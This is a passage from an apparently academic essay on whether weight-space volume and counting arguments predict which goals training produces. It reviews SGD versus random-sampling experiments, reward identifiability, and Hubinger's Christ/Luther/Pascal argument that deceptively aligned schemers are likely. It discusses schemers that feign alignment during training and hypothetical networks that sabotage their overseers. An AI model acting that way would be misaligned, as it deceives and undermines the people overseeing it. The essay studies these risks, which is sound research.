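So volume can stand in for the outcome distribution to the extent that gradient descent behaves like guess and check.

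The two methods can give different probabilities even with a single weight. In the earlier example, with loss (*w* + 1)²(*w* − 2)², both −1 and 2 fit perfectly, and gradient descent ended at 2 in 31% of runs when the starting weight came from a standard bell curve. Guess and check accepts any weight whose loss is below a tiny threshold. The loss rises equally steeply around both solutions, so the two accepted intervals have the same width, and their probabilities depend only on the height of the bell curve, 0.054 at 2 and 0.242 at −1. Guess and check therefore ends near 2 in 18% of runs. Gradient descent ends there more often because it moves every starting weight above 1/2 to 2. With a bell curve a tenth as wide, the probability of ending at 2 is about 3 in 10 million for gradient descent and about 1 in 10^65 for guess and check.

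Guess and check is infeasible on large problems, because a function that picks between two classes at random fits *n* examples with probability 1/2^*n*. For 32 examples, that is about 1 in 4 billion. With ten classes and 600 examples, the probability is 1 in 10^600. Researchers have therefore used tiny training sets, approximations or indirect ways of counting.

### Early comparisons with gradient descent

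In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and random sampling find each function. Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs and learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. After fitting 10,000 images, it labelled 100 new ones. They treated each pattern of 100 labels as a function, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. They trained a million networks with SGD and drew a million samples from an approximation of guess-and-check sampling.

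The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling. Their probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the new images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for several other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. They concluded that networks generalize mainly because of a bias present before training, and that the choice of optimizer has a secondary effect.

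This is the best evidence that volume can replace the outcome distribution, but it covers only common outcomes. In 97.7% of the SGD runs, training found a function that also appeared in the random sample. The other 2.3%, about 23,000 networks, produced label patterns that never appeared in a million random draws. The random samples also came from the approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks, rather than from actual weight settings.

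Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran guess and check, drawing uniformly random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With very few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on new data as networks from SGD. Networks from Pattern Search, another method that doesn't use gradients, were also about as accurate. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that generalization does not depend on any special property of gradient descent.

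In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) attributed the near-tie between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They used each method to produce 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 training images of 0s and 7s. When the starting weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier experiments, SGD networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guess-and-check networks 82.8%. With a standard initialization that scales each layer's weights according to its size, the accuracy of SGD networks rose to 96.3%, while that of guess-and-check networks hardly changed.

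Rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks multiplies both class scores by the same positive number, so the higher score stays higher and the prediction doesn't change. The scale therefore doesn't affect guess and check. It does affect SGD, because the gradient depends on the margin *m* by which the right class outscores the wrong one. For the usual two-class loss, log(1 + e^(−*m*)), the gradient with respect to *m* has size 0.27 when *m* is 1 and about 2 billionths when *m* is 20. Large starting weights produce large margins as soon as the network classifies the examples correctly, and learning then almost stops.

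Changing the scale of the starting weights left each classifier's share of the volume the same but greatly changed the distribution of classifiers that SGD found. Volume alone therefore cannot determine that distribution, so a better estimate of volume would not remove this problem.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training made nearly all of them better on new images. Peleg and Hein concluded that networks as good as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the training data. Their training sets had at most 32 images, so the result might not hold for larger ones.

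### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimated volume for networks far too large for guess and check. They start from a trained network, the anchor, and estimate how much of the initialization distribution lies in the surrounding region where behaviour stays nearly the same. They measure changes in behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks give identical output probabilities and grows as they differ. The region contains every weight setting reachable in a straight line from the anchor without the KL divergence from the anchor exceeding a limit, usually 0.01 nats.

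To estimate plain volume, one picks a random direction, moves away from the anchor until the behaviour has changed by the permitted amount, and records the distance *r*. With *n* weights,

volume = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of *r*^*n* over all directions).

The average is hard to estimate because a few long directions dominate it. An ellipse that is 20 units long and 0.2 wide has an area of about 3.14, but half of all random directions from its centre give an estimate below 0.063, at least fifty times too small. In a network with 1,000 weights, doubling the distance in some direction multiplies its contribution by 2^1000, or about 10^301. A sample of a few hundred directions will probably miss the long directions that dominate the average, and in practice the simple method gives an estimate millions of orders of magnitude too low.

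Scherlis and Belrose improved the method by sampling more often in directions where the weights can move far without affecting behaviour, then correcting for the uneven sampling. To find those directions in large networks, they used records that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, already keeps. The probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^*m* is at most 1 in 10^*m*, so a higher estimate is almost always a better one.

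Weights that never affect the outputs can cause the infinite plain volumes that Scherlis and Belrose found. In their set of small digit images, some pixels were blank in every test image. A weight that only multiplies one of those pixels can take any value without changing the outputs, so the region is unbounded in that direction. Weighting the volume by a bell curve makes it finite, but its size still depends on the inputs used to compare behaviour. For the language model Pythia 31M, those inputs were 20 text passages totalling 10,926 tokens. A network that matched the anchor on these passages but behaved differently elsewhere could still belong to the region.

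The estimated probability of drawing a network from Pythia 31M's region at random was about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

or 1 in a number with 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe correctly 4.5 million times in a row. Such a small volume does not make the network an unlikely product of training, because training increases the probability of all low-loss networks by an astronomical factor. Volume can help only when we compare regions that fit the data about equally well.

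They made one such comparison by training two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights: a normal one and a "poisoned" one, whose loss included an extra term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fit the ordinary training data but did worse on new images. Its estimated volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but fell below it around step 30,000, when the poisoned network's losses on the poison set and on other new images diverged sharply. It was still smaller at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis implies.

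However, the hypothesis is about the total volume of good networks compared with bad ones. If each bad region were a million times smaller than a good one, but there were a billion bad regions for every good one, a network picked at random from those that fit the training data would usually be bad. Comparing two individual regions cannot rule this out.

Scherlis and Belrose also say it is "still unclear how close our estimates are to the ground truth". They were surprised that using the full curvature around a small network barely improved on the simple method, while a cruder approximation helped a lot. The Pythia figure amounts to about 39 bits per weight, but 16 are normally enough to store a language model. The true volume is therefore probably much larger than estimated, unless training moved many weights into the far tails of the starting bell curve.

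### Volume ratios and density ratios

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that real training arrives at weight settings strictly according to their starting probability and their loss. In a loss valley that is steeper in one direction than another, gradient descent squeezes the weights together much faster along the steep direction, which distorts the distribution within the valley. They find it more plausible that training lands in each valley roughly as often as starting probability and loss would predict.

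They also give a formula for the error that comes from relying on volume. For two regions *A* and *B* that both fit the data,

*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = (volume of *A* / volume of *B*) × (density of *A* / density of *B*),

where density is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the starting probability of the settings in a region. In the one-weight example, the region around 2 has 0.22 times the volume of the region around −1, and training gives it twice the density. The odds are therefore about 0.45 to 1, which is the 31% that gradient descent produces.

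A weaker version of the volume hypothesis requires only that the volume ratio have a larger effect than the density ratio on a logarithmic scale. We could then use volume to predict which of two outcomes is more probable, but possibly not by how much. The one-weight example with the narrow bell curve meets this condition. Volume favours −1 by a factor of about 10^65, while density favours 2 by a factor of about 4 × 10^58. Someone who looked only at volume would correctly expect −1 to be more common, but would overestimate the odds by 58 orders of magnitude.

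The density ratio can depend on both the optimizer and the starting weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that optimizers such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions, which might explain why they often generalize worse than SGD. If so, volume predicts the outcome of some training runs better than others, even when the architecture and data are the same.

### Theorems about random fitting networks

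Theorists have studied guess and check in models simple enough for proofs, such as matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several matrices (grids of adjustable numbers). More matrices make the model deeper, and larger inner dimensions make it wider. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved in 2025 that guess and check generalizes worse in wider models of this kind and better in deeper ones. As far as they knew, the width result was the first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent.

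*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks. Suppose that each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*M* and *M*, and that a small network with *d* layers of *w* units could explain the data. A larger network, with *D* layers of *W* units, can contain a copy of the small one and use strongly negative biases to keep its extra units switched off. A switched-off unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any value. The copied weights can also vary slightly without much effect. Every small network that works therefore corresponds to a large volume of bigger networks that work.

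With *n* training examples, a random fitting network is very likely to be wrong on at most a share of roughly

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* / *n*

of new inputs, leaving out constants and logarithms. If *w* is 10, *d* is 2, *W* is 1,000 and *D* is 10, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. Madhow and Wang also proved a version for data in which some labels are false. Fitting *m* false labels adds a term proportional to *m*, so a few of them do limited damage.

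This strongly supports the first half of the volume hypothesis, at least when a small network can explain the data. It doesn't address the second half, because the theorem is about guess and check, which Madhow and Wang call an unrealistic learning rule. They chose it to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's. The theorem also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A network could do well on such inputs and still behave badly in a kind of situation that never or almost never came up in training.

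### Counting networks that fit more data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, used simulation methods from physics to study larger training sets than guess and check can handle. On four tasks, they estimated the volume of each combination of training loss and accuracy (or loss) on new data. At low training loss, the networks that filled most of the volume generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

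The result supports the idea that most of the volume of networks that fit the training data generalizes well. But SGD did worse than the typical fitting network, so it was not sampling networks in proportion to their volume. Peleg and Hein had found the opposite mismatch, with SGD doing better than guess and check.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* proposes that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. The researchers tested this on networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1, so volume was a count of weight settings. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958, or about 10^22,866, possible settings.

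They estimated the relative counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings. Each step flips a few weights and counts the training and test images the new network gets right. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how many settings share each pair of scores. It raises a pair's estimate each time the walk visits it, and makes moves towards pairs with high estimates less likely. The estimates stop changing much when the walk visits all the pairs about equally often. If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, equal visits require an estimate a thousand times as high, so the estimates give the relative counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

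The smallest network produced these results on handwritten digits, where random guessing would score 10%:

| Training images | Most common accuracy among fitting networks | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD with small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The counts fall so steeply on either side of the most common accuracy that guess and check would almost certainly find a network close to it. With 30 training images, gradient descent found networks with twice that accuracy. Such networks would be extremely improbable by volume alone.

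The gap between the typical fitting network and gradient descent shrank from 30.2 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. The researchers also tested two other architectures and a second dataset, of clothing images, and compared each with both forms of gradient descent. The gap shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four.

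Whether gradient descent and guess and check are converging depends partly on how we measure the gap. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a difference in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve. The typical fitting network in the table made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio of its errors to SGD's fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The trend supports the explanation based on the amount of data, but it doesn't show that the two methods would agree if the training set were large enough.

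The evidence on width and depth is also mixed. The table shows how the accuracy of guess and check on new data changes with the size of the network:

| Work | Networks | Wider | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Image classifiers, at most 32 training images | About the same | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | Two-valued weights, 30 to 600 training images | Better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |

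In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD improved with width while guess and check stayed about the same, so volume became a worse guide to training as the networks got wider. Adding depth made guess and check worse, and either made SGD worse or had no effect on it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* attributes its different results to the particular networks and datasets. That may be right, but it gives us no rule for extrapolating to a large language model, which is wider and deeper than any of these networks and has much more training data.

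### What volume could tell us about goals

None of these experiments measured goals. Most measured accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data, and a schemer could be as accurate on such data as a model that isn't scheming. So gradient descent and guess-and-check could produce equally accurate networks but produce schemers at different rates.

Comparing the volumes of schemers and non-schemers, as Turner asked, would give the odds of a schemer only if we also knew the density ratio. Estimating the two volumes accurately enough would also be very difficult. For a network like Pythia 31M, an error of one part in a million in the exponent changes the volume by a factor of 10^360. Such errors would matter less if they were the same for both kinds of network, but we have no evidence that they would be.

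Volume does carry some information about what training finds. In the experiment with even and odd digits, it predicted the probabilities of the common outcomes to within about a factor of ten. Evidence that schemers fill most of the fitting volume would therefore be a reason for concern. Evidence that they fill very little of it would be only mildly reassuring, because gradient descent regularly found two-valued networks that were extremely rare among those that fit.

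Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming and other hidden behaviour in individual models. They also suggest measuring a different region, the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The probability that initialization falls in that region is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour. Measuring it would require working out how training moves the weights, which people who reason from volume were hoping to avoid.

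## From behaviour to goals

An outcome distribution gives the probabilities of networks, but the arguments about AI risk concern goals. To get from one to the other, we need a labelling rule *g* that assigns a goal to every trained network *w*. The probability of a goal *G* is then

*P*(*G*) = the probability that training ends in a network *w* for which *g*(*w*) = *G*.

These probabilities add up to 1 if every network gets exactly one label, which can be "no goal" or "a mixture". But the formula works for any labelling rule, so the distribution over goals is definite only if something determines which rule to use.

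### Two labellings of eighteen settings

The unit with 18 possible settings is small enough that we can fully compare two possible rules for inferring goals from behaviour. Suppose its inputs report whether there is a coin ahead (*x*₁) and whether the end of the level is in sight (*x*₂), and an output of 1 makes a game character run forward. Under the first rule, a setting pursues coins if the character runs whenever there is a coin ahead. Under the second, a setting pursues coins if the coin sometimes makes the character run when it would otherwise have stood still, and never makes it stop.

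| Rule for "pursues coins" | Share of all 18 settings | Share of the 6 that fit the earlier training data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs whenever there is a coin | 7/18 (39%) | 5/6 (83%) |
| The coin makes a difference | 4/18 (22%) | 1/6 (17%) |

Most of the gap comes from the four settings under which the unit runs whether or not there is a coin. Two people can agree on every weight and every output of the unit and still disagree about whether it pursues coins under those settings, so no further experiment on the unit would settle the question. Similarly, the CoinRun agent kept reaching the coin on its training levels, but it would have run to the end of the level even without one.

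### Goal slots and goals as descriptions

Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of what such labels describe. According to goal realism, a goal is a component of the network that explains its behaviour. Carlsmith had observed that some analyses of scheming picture a "goal-achieving engine" with a separate "goal slot", so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect the engine. According to goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favour, a network learns many habits, which different situations trigger, and people use the word "goal" to summarize the resulting behaviour.

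The dispute matters for counting because the philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to save the principle of indifference by restricting it to variables that explain the others. If a goal slot explains an AI's behaviour, we could be indifferent between the goals it might contain without being indifferent between behaviours. The four-digit addition parody counts behaviours, so it would not then undermine the argument about schemers. Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's restriction and the idea of a goal slot.

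Their first objection is that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that a fully separate slot forces a network to keep information that is useless for its current goal, and to give up shortcuts that suit only that goal.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If *N* were very large, the planner would find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than a cunning campaign against lawsuits. They admit that real internal searches would be less crude, but expect them to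 have the same weakness.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies aims at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all black dots are flies, natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, while Belrose and Pope conclude that the frog has no perfectly precise aim. They add that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. A reductionist can therefore tell many goals apart by changing the scenario, as the experimenters did when they moved the coin in CoinRun, but someone has to decide which possible scenarios count.

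Hubinger made a detailed case for explicit goals in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He assumed that developers will eventually train models in environments so varied that a model can do well only by understanding the world and what its trainers want. Such a model needs general machinery for working out how to accomplish many tasks, so he pictured it as a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective for the procedure to pursue. He doubted that real models would look exactly like this, but thought that conclusions drawn from it would generalize. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes added that anyone who asks about powerful AI is already assuming a system capable of long-term planning and deception, so it is irrelevant that most networks lack those abilities.

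Millidge's argument that knowing how to reach other goals is wasteful is weakest for models of this kind, because a network that has to handle thousands of tasks uses that knowledge. Language models can already pursue many different objectives that a user writes in the prompt. The prompt works somewhat like a goal slot, but the user fills it, so we cannot learn what it will contain by counting possible weights. Neither side has shown whether training also writes a lasting objective into the weights.

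Even if an AI had a real slot for its goals, that would not give us a measure over what could fill it. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* imagined AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, with a random string of bits in its slot for values, where shorter strings are more probable. The commenter would have bet at odds of 999,999 to 1 that the result would not be an AI devoted to building cat-girls. The post's author agreed with the general idea, but replied that the exact answer is undefined because there is no privileged way to encode values as bits.

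### One policy, many goals

If we cannot find a slot, we have to infer goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour settles on its own. They were writing about people, but the proof applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to every action in every state, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still has to find a pair that satisfies

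*p*(*R*) = π.

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π. To prove this, let *p* be a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose an agent collects every coin it can reach. It may value coins and plan well, hate coins and reliably choose the worst action by its own standards, or value nothing and collect coins by reflex. All three descriptions predict the same action in every state, so watching the agent in more environments would not show which is correct.

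Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and found that simplicity does little to exclude the odd descriptions. If a pair fits the policy π, running its planner on its reward function produces π. A few more lines of code can then turn π into the reflex planner paired with a reward of zero everywhere, or into a planner that maximises immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does. In any reasonable programming language, these odd pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

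Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so "values coins and plans well" is about as simple as "hates coins and plans perversely". If the two descriptions differ in length by at most ten bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes one at most 1,024 times as probable as the other. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the descriptions people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable description of a person must include many details about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

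Some labels can still be better than others despite this result. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. One such assumption might be that agents are roughly competent at getting what they want, which excludes the coin-hater. We can also look inside a neural network, which the theorem does not allow for, but we would need a further assumption to say which parts are the planner and which are the reward. A labelling rule for networks therefore has to include such assumptions, and two people who make different ones can calculate different probabilities from the same training runs.

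### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Some ambiguity remains even when we know exactly how the agent plans. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable with unlimited data. One type of agent they considered is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it sometimes chooses badly but makes mistakes less often when they would lose it more reward. Only two kinds of change to such an agent's reward function leave its policy the same.

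One is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state *s*, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts rewards at each step. Then add

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for every move. For example, let an agent walk from a start to a corridor and from there to a coin, with a reward of 0 for entering the corridor and 1 for taking the coin. If γ is 0.9, the walk is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now let Φ be 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. The reward becomes 9 for entering the corridor and −9 for taking the coin, and the walk is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. Read literally, one reward function favours coins and the other favours corridors and penalizes coins. No behaviour can distinguish them, because the same formula adjusts the reward for every other move too.

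The other change shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as a reward of 101 for A and −99 for B. But if the action always leads to B in a new environment, its expected reward is 1 under the first reward function and −99 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's results change, its expected reward could be any number. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, it can't be shifted in this way.

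An optimal agent's behaviour reveals even less about its reward than a Boltzmann-rational agent's does, because it doesn't show how bad the agent considers the actions it avoids. It also leaves the reward largely undetermined in states the agent never visits.

One remedy is to treat all the reward functions that we cannot tell apart from behaviour as one goal. Each such class then has a definite probability under the outcome distribution. These classes are enough if we only want to predict optimal behaviour in the same environment. But reward functions that are equivalent during training can lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and a schemer is dangerous because of what it would do elsewhere. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity, but someone still has to choose the environments, as with the reductionist's scenarios.

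### One Christ and many Pascals

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contains a well-known count of goals, based on Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three kinds of people who would follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus Christ, who follows it because he already wants exactly what God wants, stands for a model that has the intended goal built in. Martin Luther, who studies the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says, stands for a model that wants to find out and do what its trainers intend. Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but is afraid of going to hell, stands for a schemer.

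Hubinger said that there is "essentially only one" Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are more Luthers, because there are several equivalent Bibles to consult and several ways to consult them. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. From this he inferred that specifying a Pascal probably takes fewer bits than specifying either of the others. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* uses the same analogy. It claims that a random model with the right training behaviour is likely to be deceptive, and infers that we should expect training to produce a deceptive model by default. That passage does not say what distribution the random model comes from.

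Turner objected that, because of a network's internal symmetries, an unlimited number of weight settings can produce even the supposedly unique "Christ" model. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining an argument at a very high level.

Turner is right that the number of goals is not the number of weight settings. But his point alone does not reverse the ratio, because reordering the units multiplies the number of settings for nearly every function by the same factor. How many settings lead to each goal matters, and so does how likely training is to reach them. If the one Christ had a million settings and each of a thousand Pascals had a hundred, Christ would have ten times as many settings as all the Pascals together.

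Hubinger also gave a version of the argument that doesn't count goals equally. All three kinds of model need the same world model and optimization procedure, so they differ only in the length of their objectives. If the objective sits in a slot of fixed size, a shorter objective leaves more bits free, as a shorter program did in the count of programs. A schemer with a 50-bit objective would then have 2^450, or about 10^135, times as many settings as an aligned model with a 500-bit one. This reasoning is sound for a machine with such a slot, but it depends on the machine having one.

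It also depends on the lengths, which nobody knows. Carlsmith estimated that a schemer's goal would save at most about 50 bits, assuming that a goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. Hubinger thought the right pointer would be hard to specify because so many others are almost right. He said it was unclear whether the aligned model's disadvantage is 10 bits (a factor of about 1,000) or 10,000 bits (a factor of about 10^3,010). He granted that a schemer is slower, because it has to work out each time that playing along serves its goal, but he doubted that a preference for speed would be strong enough to prevent scheming.

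### How finely to divide goals

Hubinger's initial count depends on defining Christ narrowly and counting every variation among the Pascals separately. A model that wants almost exactly what its trainers want doesn't count as a Christ, but a Pascal who wants steel paperclips and one who wants plastic paperclips count as two Pascals. We could just as well count a thousand slightly different versions of good intentions separately and treat all the Pascals who want paperclips as one.

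Behaviour can leave open how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If a list of statements describes the mouse's goal, adding one more statement gives a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell from the mouse's behaviour where the list should end.

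Dividing one goal into several changes the probability of the other goals if all goals are counted as equally likely, but not if probabilities come from the distribution of training outcomes. Suppose a model can pursue helpfulness, staples or paperclips. If each goal is equally likely, helpfulness has a probability of 1/3. Dividing paperclips into ten colours makes 12 goals, so the probability of helpfulness drops to 1/12, although no network has changed. Now suppose 1,000 training runs produce 700 helpful models, 200 that pursue staples and 100 that pursue paperclips. Sorting the last 100 by paperclip colour leaves the share of helpful models at 70%.

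A different weakness of the outcome distribution is that it needs a boundary for each goal. If 100 of the 700 helpful models flatter users who don't want to hear the truth, the share of helpful models is 60% or 70%, depending on whether flatterers count as helpful. A vague boundary therefore gives a range instead of a single number. The range will often be narrow enough to be useful, but it can be very wide, as when two definitions of coin-seeking gave 17% and 83%.

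*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares describing a mind by its goals to projecting a globe onto a flat map. A mind is far more complex than any description of its goals, and reducing it to that description can distort proportions, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The comparison fits the uniform count well. But we can avoid the distortion by adding up the probabilities of all the networks with a given label, much as a mapmaker could write each country's true area on the globe before flattening it. To do this, we must know the probabilities of the networks and agree on which networks get each label.

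### Measuring goals in language models

Anyone trying to measure the goals of real models has to deal with all these choices. MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this measure can fail when nothing the system does affects the result. If a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs, aimless running looks the same as trying to reach the hole. They conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, and cannot reveal an objective property of the system.

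Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights, because networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. They concede that the classifiers' biases might explain the failure. Another limitation is that sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very minimal sense.

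Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success looking inside a larger model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than the layout of a particular grid.

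The researchers then trained small networks to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually placed the goal square close to its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may have come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But simple changes to the internal activity did not reliably change the model's moves, so nobody has shown that the activity they decoded causes the behaviour.

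When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt supplied one goal, and the weights may have supplied a weak second one. A labelling rule would need a threshold for how strong such an attraction must be to count as a goal.

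Several recent papers test whether a model's preferences stay the same from one question to the next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices were largely coherent. The models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their attitudes to risk differed by a factor of nearly four between model families. However, coherent choices about economic content did not mean that the models ignored economically irrelevant features, and the paper leaves open whether the preferences persist in other economic settings.

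*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term benefits when the same choice appeared in eight scenarios. Some models' preference for the long term shifted by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios, while others' barely changed.

Repeating one task can make a model look more single-minded. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and five models chose their own goals in a learning task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly, and separate instances of the same model behaved much alike. Those instances shared one set of weights, so the study did not measure how much the choice of goal would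 vary between training seeds.

On this evidence, a language model has a collection of tendencies, some steady and some dependent on the prompt or framing, rather than one goal across all contexts. Similarly, Hubinger said in answer to a question that real models, like people, would probably be a messy mixture of his three types. The outcome distribution still gives a definite probability that training produces a network that behaves in a certain way in a certain context.

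Combining the answers for many situations also requires choosing what to measure and how to weight the situations. Suppose 100 trained networks sabotage their overseers in 1% of test situations on average. One network may do so every time and the rest never, or each of the 100 may do so in one situation out of 100. The share of networks that ever sabotage their overseers is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. The average itself depends on the weights, so computing it requires a measure over situations even when the distribution over networks is known perfectly.

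## Which training runs count, and whether the choice matters

Even if everyone agreed on how to label goals, an outcome distribution would describe only the training process that produces it. People who worry about AI mostly want to know about systems that nobody has designed yet. To assign probabilities to those systems' goals, we have to decide which training runs to include and how to weight them.

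### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases within which we take a frequency or probability. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) says the problem arises when we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Suppose 95% of 50-year-old women in some country live to 65, compared with 88% of those who smoke and 98% of those who run marathons. A woman of that age who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three classes. We could look only at women who do both, but the records may contain just a dozen of them, and if we add a few more details, she will be the only member of her class.

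Hájek argues that the reference class problem, usually raised against frequentism (the view that probabilities are frequencies), also affects versions of the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are physical tendencies. He thinks the versions that avoid it are too uninformative to guide our reasoning. An outcome distribution is close to a physical tendency, since a definite procedure produces it, but it also depends on how we describe the procedure, for instance on whether the description fixes the seed.

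Hájek thinks every probability is conditional on something, so we should stop asking which class gives an event its true probability. The woman's probability of reaching 65 given that she smokes and her probability given that she runs marathons are different quantities, and both figures can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't settle which figure she should rely on when she buys life insurance.

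### From one recipe to all future AI

A model that a company plans to train next year belongs to a series of ever wider classes:

| Runs in the class | What varies | What determines the weights | Runs to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact recipe | Seed and hardware noise | The random number generator | Often one, for a large model |
| Versions of that recipe | Also data, step sizes and rewards | The engineers' decisions | A few, mostly small |
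| One company's designs | Also architecture and training method | The company's plans | Its earlier models |
| All future advanced AI | Everything | Nothing that anyone has measured | None |

For one exact recipe, the probability of a bad goal is definite, but we have hardly any data on it. Under the formula for clean samples from the many-seed studies, a single run without a bad outcome rules out only rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

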